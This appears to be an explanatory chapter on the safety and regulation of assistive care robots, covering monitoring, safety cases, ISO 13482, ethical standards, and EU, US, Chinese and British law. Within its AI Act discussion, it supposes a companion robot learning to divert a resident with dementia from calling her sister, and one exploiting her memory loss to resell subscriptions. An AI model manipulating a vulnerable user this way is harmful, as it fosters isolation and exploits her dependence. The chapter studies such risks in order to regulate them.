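A robot that passed every test can become unsafe because the person it assists changes. *Assuring Safety for Assistive Robots in Health and Social Care* calls for more research on how a progressive condition affects safety. The software also changes, sometimes without the household knowing, when a company updates a language model on its servers. Zhao and colleagues note that a significant update or a new environment can alter the failure rate, so 21,900 failure-free trials with the old version do not prove that the new one is safe.

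| Change | Review when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Decline in the resident | She needs help with a step she used to manage | She can no longer stop the robot or call for help |
| New software | Any update arrives, including on remote servers | It fails a safety test that the old version passed |
| Falling response to warnings | She acts on 5 or fewer of 10 minor warnings in a month, down from a usual 8 | She hears an urgent warning and ignores it |

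The thresholds in the last row are examples, and chance alone can trigger the review. If the resident still acts on 80% of minor warnings on average, she will act on five or fewer out of ten in about 3% of months, so there is a 33% chance of at least one needless review in a year. A phone call from a nurse is therefore a reasonable response to crossing the threshold, but removing the robot is not.

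The household also needs to know what the robot will do when told to stop, since an abrupt halt is not always safe. The resident's robot can finish moving out of her way, park and stay there, while the dispenser's own alarm takes over the reminders.

Monitoring works only if the records are detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs that don't record the type of each error can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to use the logs cautiously. For a fall detector, four errors in 50,000 checks could mean four needless calls or four missed falls. The paper also describes a way to judge whether an intervention prevented an accident. The robot saves the sensor data from just before it acted, and analysts use a simulation to estimate what would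 have happened otherwise, though the estimate depends on their model.

The records should also cover emotional harm. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) predicts that accidents will be more common with social robots than with industrial robots, which work behind safety cages with trained operators. It recommends taking deception, over-reliance and loss of dignity as seriously as physical injuries.

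### Building the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here the main claim could be that the reminder is safe enough for this resident, in this home, until the next review. The team divides this claim into smaller ones and looks for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
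|---|---|---|
| The team has found the serious hazards | Hazard table checked by the resident, her daughter and a nurse | A near miss that is not in the table |
| She will not take a double dose | Tests of the lock, including without power | A spare box of tablets in the kitchen |
| Reminders will not make her fall | Staged trials with people who walk unsteadily | All the participants heard well, but she doesn't |
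| Reminders do not shame her | Monthly talks with a nurse | She says all is well out of politeness |
| The robot will stay safe | Monitoring records and tests after updates | Nobody reads the records |

*CUBICS* (2026) describes research that turns tests, field data and near misses into explicit levels of confidence, which assessors can raise or lower as evidence arrives. If the nurse finds a spare box of tablets on a visit, the claim about double doses fails even though the lock has passed every test. The nurse can restore the claim by taking the box away and asking the daughter to check the dispenser's record before she reminds her mother.

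## Standards and laws that apply to care robots

The safety case covers one robot in one home. The laws that apply to that robot depend mainly on its intended purpose, which is the use its maker states in the instructions, on the label and in advertising. Two robots with identical parts can therefore fall under different rules.

### How the stated purpose decides the rules

| What the maker sells | Likely category | Main consequence |
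|---|---|---|
| A table-top device that talks and gives reminders | Consumer product | It must be safe in foreseeable home use |
| A wheeled robot with an arm that fetches things | Machine | The maker must assess mechanical and software hazards |
| A robot that treats depression or advises on missed doses | Medical device | The maker needs clinical evidence, and often an outside assessor |
| A robot that remembers the user and keeps her company | Companion AI | Some places require disclosure and a suicide procedure |

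A robot can belong to several categories at once. The 84-year-old resident's robot probably counts as a machine because it moves, and as a companion AI because it talks to her every day and remembers what she said.

In European law, a medical device is a product whose maker intends it to diagnose, prevent, monitor or treat disease, or to compensate for a disability. A feeding arm sold to people who cannot use their hands probably qualifies, but the same arm sold to a hotel kitchen does not. Software that decides whether a resident should take a missed dose is probably a medical device too, while a simple alarm that reminds her to take her tablets at a set time probably is not.

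This gives makers a reason to claim less. A company that advertises relief from depression has to support that claim with clinical evidence under the medical rules, but one that advertises relief from loneliness can avoid those rules because loneliness is not a disease. A family comparing the two robots may see little difference between the claims.

### What ISO 13482 requires

The main safety standard for robots like the resident's is *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and usually cited as ISO 13482. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

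The 2014 edition focuses on three types of robot. Mobile servant robots, such as the resident's, move around to handle objects or exchange information. Physical assistant robots support or strengthen the user's movements, and person carriers transport people. The standard excludes toys, industrial and military robots, and robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres per hour. It also excludes medical devices, so it no longer covers a robot whose maker starts claiming that it treats an illness.

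The maker must look for hazards, especially wrong decisions by the robot, differences in users' knowledge and physical condition, and sudden movements by people or pets. It must then reduce the risks, first through safer design, then through protective measures, and last through information for the user. Design comes first because safeguards can fail and people may not follow instructions. For the resident, a base too narrow to block the hallway is safer design, and a sensor that slows the robot near her is a protective measure. A warning in the manual against using the robot near unsteady people would not help, since the robot is meant for unsteady people like her.

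ISO 13482 defines a safe state as one in which the robot presents no impending hazard, so a robot that has stopped between a resident and the wall she is holding for support is not in a safe state.

The standard contains no agreed figures for how hard a robot may hit someone. ISO acknowledged that in 2014 there were no complete, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts. A maker may use figures from elsewhere if it can show they are appropriate. ISO also cautioned that the distances and approach speeds in a related machinery standard might not suit older people or children, and said future editions might include more complete figures for such groups.

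### The second edition and its critics

BSI's *Robotics*, a page from Britain's national standards body, explains why the standard needed revising. In 2014, makers had little experience of service robots in real use, and the market has since split into many types of robot with different hazards. The first edition also took too little account of which safety components makers could buy.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft sent out for comment, covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots. A table-top robot such as ElliQ fits this scope more clearly than it fits the three types in the 2014 standard. The draft drops person carriers, adds requirements on cyber security, data protection and riding in lifts, and has a separate heading for mental stress. When makers decide how reliable a safety function must be, they have to consider how severe the harm could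 be, how likely it is and whether the person could avoid it. Whether the person could avoid harm matters a great deal in care, because the resident cannot move away quickly.

The final text may differ from that draft. In June 2026, ISO still listed the second edition as a final draft in the approval phase. The 2014 edition remains in force until the second is published, so a buyer should check which edition a robot's certificate refers to. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a planned standard for hazards that service and industrial robots share, was only a working draft in April 2026.

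Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, considers the revision of ISO 13482 inadequate for homes. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that safety depends on both the robot and the person, because the robot changes what the person does, and the person's response changes what the robot perceives and does next. The standard identifies hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but Lee objects that it sets no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for the hazards that arise from this interaction.

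Part of this criticism needs qualifying, because BSI describes a companion document, ISO/TR 23482-1, that contains test methods for personal care robots. However, the maker decides which tests its robot needs, based on its own risk assessment, and may use others instead. Compliance with the standard is voluntary, so the complaint about enforcement is better directed at lawmakers.

Lee's point about limits is harder to answer. Lee asks whose gait should set the baseline, and argues that the working groups do not systematically include the older people who will use these robots. A robot can pass a collision test with a stationary dummy and still get into the sidestepping dance that two of Winfield's robots fell into. A committee could write a test in which people who walk with a stick meet the robot in a narrow hallway, and testers count how often someone lets go of the rail or takes an extra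 step. Someone would still have to choose the walkers and the pass mark.

An IEEE study group of more than 60 people has called for guidelines on safe and trustworthy interaction with humanoids, including behaviour that people can interpret, according to The Robot Report. Sárosi found that current research has been slow to adapt safety standards to new technology.

### Standards for ethical design

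ISO 13482 does not address whether a robot should let a user believe that it loves them. The British standard BS 8611, first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, is a guide to ethical hazards in robots. Designers use it to check for problems such as deception, loss of privacy and excessive attachment, much as they would check for physical hazards such as sharp edges. Hyodol's line about having waited all day for its owner would be one such ethical hazard.

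IEEE 7001, a 2021 transparency standard, is more specific. It describes levels of explanation that designers can test. At a lower level, the user gets a manual. At a higher level, she can ask the robot why it did something. At a still higher level, she can ask what it would do in a situation she describes, as the resident did when she asked what it would do if she fell.

Both standards help a team that already wants to avoid these harms. BS 8611 gives guidance but sets no pass mark, and a maker can ignore either standard unless a customer demands it. A care service could make that demand when it buys robots, for instance by requiring a written list of ethical hazards and the maker's response to each.

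### European law in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Robot makers now have several compliance deadlines.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI |
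| 9 December 2026 | New liability rules for products sold from then on |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, replacing a directive from 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for emotion recognition |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices, and matching rules for machinery |

Until January 2027, the Machinery Directive applies to robots that count as machines. Some household appliances fall under electrical or radio rules instead, so the maker of a home robot has to establish which rules apply. The regulation that replaces the directive covers psychological stress from interacting with a machine, as well as crushing and impact. Where relevant, a machine that learns must also communicate its planned actions in a way people can understand. For example, if a robot tells a resident that it is going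 to fetch her glasses, she can correct a wrong guess about what she wants before the robot moves.

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains how the July changes affect machines that use AI. To spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments, lawmakers stopped most of the AI Act's high-risk duties from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that how well these requirements work will depend on what the Commission writes.

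The July regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, which is one of the tests for whether AI in a product is high-risk. The definition covers AI intended by its maker to prevent harm, and AI whose failure would endanger health or safety. It excludes AI used only for convenience or assistance, if a failure would not be dangerous. Software that stops the robot before it hits the resident is therefore a safety component, while software that chooses songs for her clearly is not. The anticoagulant reminder is a less clear case, because its maker may call it a convenience, but if it fails she could miss a dose that protects her from a stroke.

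The maker of a medical device must assess its clinical benefit as well as its risk. Makers can declare most devices in the lowest risk class compliant themselves, while higher classes need an outside assessor. The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply only where the device needs such an assessment. European law also requires a medical device maker to give six months' notice before it stops supplying a device, if stopping could seriously harm patients. This duty concerns the supply of devices, so it does not clearly cover a company that stops running the servers behind robots it has already sold.

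If a robot is not a medical device, the General Product Safety Regulation covers some risks that more specific laws do not. It requires makers of consumer products to consider risks to older and disabled people, and the effects of software that learns. The new liability rules let people claim compensation for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. A resident who became depressed after a robot left her isolated could in principle make such a claim, but she would have to show that a defect in the robot caused the depression.

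### What the AI Act requires

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the maker did not intend the distortion. A robot that used a resident's memory loss to sell her the same subscription every week would be a strong case for enforcement.

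The ban is harder to apply to dependence. Suppose the robot's software has learned to start another story whenever she mentions phoning her sister, and after six months she has stopped calling. A regulator would have to show that the software exploited her dementia, that it changed her behaviour and that losing touch with her sister was significant harm. A quarrel or her sister's illness might explain the change equally well. The records of calls and visits described earlier could help settle this, but the ban does not require a household robot to keep them.

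The rules on emotion recognition depend on where the robot works and what it measures. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so a care home's robot may not score nurses' moods. Inferring a resident's emotions is legal, but the system counts as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, its maker will have to manage risks, test accuracy and provide for human oversight.

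The definition covers systems that infer "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, such as a face, voice or way of moving. It excludes software that judges sadness only from typed words and software that detects pain or tiredness. It is less clear whether it includes software that infers from a resident's walk that she is heading for the bathroom. The drafters' examples are all emotions, such as shame and amusement, which suggests that it does not. But a maker whose robot combines gait, face and voice to infer what a resident wants should get legal advice before relying on that reading.

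The high-risk duties include checking for bias, such as face-reading software's tendency to misread older faces. The July regulation allows makers to process sensitive data, such as a Parkinson's diagnosis, when strictly necessary to find and correct such errors. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

Since 2 August 2026, makers have also had to ensure that people are told by their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Cooley, a law firm, lists this among the duties that the July changes did not postpone. A resident with dementia may understand the notice but forget it within days. If she then asks the robot whether it has eaten, the maker has already met this duty, but she will be corrected only if the robot answers truthfully.

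Makers can also avoid the high-risk duties for many robots for years. A maker that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A resident could receive a new mood-reading robot in 2029 that has never met the 2027 requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which may help people who get robots from a municipal care service. How many robots stay exempt will depend heavily on whether a new language model on the maker's servers counts as a significant change.

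### American laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have two of the first American laws on AI companions. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, covers systems that simulate a human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. ElliQ probably fits that description. The operator must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. It must also tell users, at the start of an interaction but no more than once a day, that they are not talking to a human, and repeat this every three hours if the interaction continues.

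The three-hour rule makes sense for someone absorbed in a long text chat. It would rarely apply to people who talk to a robot 60 times a day for a minute or two at a time, so in practice they would get one notice a day.

California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice that the companion is not human only if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. Operators must also have and publish a suicide-prevention procedure. The law exempts simple voice assistants on stand-alone devices unless they sustain a relationship with the user, so a robot that remembers the name of a user's late husband could lose the exemption. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The strongest protections, including reminders to take a break, apply only to children. Lawmakers dropped a proposal that would have addressed dependence more directly by restricting unpredictable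 rewards that keep people talking.

A 2025 Illinois law prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, so a robot's intended purpose matters there too. A company could probably sell Blossom's exercises as self-help, but advertising the robot as a therapist would be illegal.

### China's approach to dependence

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025 that go much further on emotional harm. Providers would not be allowed to design services with the aim of replacing social contact or creating dependence. They would have to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. If someone clearly threatens suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

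Under the draft's separate provisions for older people, providers must help these users set an emergency contact and may not offer services that imitate their relatives. A robot that spoke as a resident's late husband would break this rule, although some families might want one. The draft also requires providers to handle the end of a service properly, for example by giving advance notice, though notice alone does not keep a robot working.

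These provisions reduce privacy, because a provider can detect dependence only by monitoring how someone feels and behaves. The measures may change from the draft, so a maker planning to sell in China needs to check the final wording.

### Britain's position

Britain has no law specifically for care robots. *Automating the Home*, a 2025 report from the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, found no clear framework for regulating socially assistive robots in people's homes. It also warned that standards for industrial and hospital robots do not adequately cover places with children, pets and untrained users. Massimiliano Zecca, an engineer at Loughborough University, co-led the report, which the university summarises in *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective*.

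The report makes nine recommendations. It calls for home safety standards based on ISO 13482 and enforced through national legislation, ethical guidelines on consent and human oversight, stronger data protection, a national system for monitoring robots in use, and a dedicated regulator. The other four cover design around the person, funding, training and compatibility with health services.

Britain has no specific framework for care robots, but general laws on product safety, machinery, medical devices and personal data still protect users, and Britain has adopted ISO 13482 as a national standard. BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots* explains the standard to consumers, with examples such as fetching drinks and helping someone out of bed. Northern Ireland also follows European machinery law under its post-Brexit arrangements, as a Northern Ireland Assembly document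 sets out.

The practical problem is divided responsibility. If the resident's robot startles her, misreads her refusal and sends the wrong record to a nurse, the incident may concern a product safety authority, the data protection regulator and the care service. A dedicated regulator could examine the whole incident, but it would need expertise in both machinery and care, and it could add another layer of approval without closing the gaps. In the university's summary, none of the nine recommendations deals directly with emotional dependence or with a maker that closes down.

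### Duties and gaps for the resident's robot

Suppose a company sells the resident's robot in the European Union for reminders, conversation and fetching, and makes no medical claims for it. The robot also reads her mood from her face. The Cyber Resilience Act is the most relevant law on the end of service. From December 2027, it will normally require makers to provide security updates for at least five years. A maker that is closing and can no longer meet its duties must try to tell users beforehand. Neither duty ensures that the robot's reminders will keep working.

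In the table, "partly" means that the duty covers only some cases or only some of the harm.

| Duty | Bodily harm | Misread intentions | Dependence | End of service | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce risks under ISO 13482 (voluntary) | Yes | Partly | No | No | No agreed impact limits for frail people |
| Meet machinery law | Yes | Partly | No | No | AI requirements may not apply until August 2028 |
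| Meet general product safety law | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No defined level of dependence makes a product unsafe |
| Do not exploit her age or disability | Partly | No | Partly | No | Gradual harm is hard to prove |
| Tell her that she is dealing with an AI | No | No | Partly | No | She may forget the notice |
| Meet high-risk duties for reading her mood | Partly | Partly | No | No | Models sold before December 2027 can escape them |
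| Provide security updates and warn of closure | Partly | No | No | Partly | The robot may still stop working |
| Compensate her for harm from a defect | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | It applies only after the harm, and she must prove the cause |
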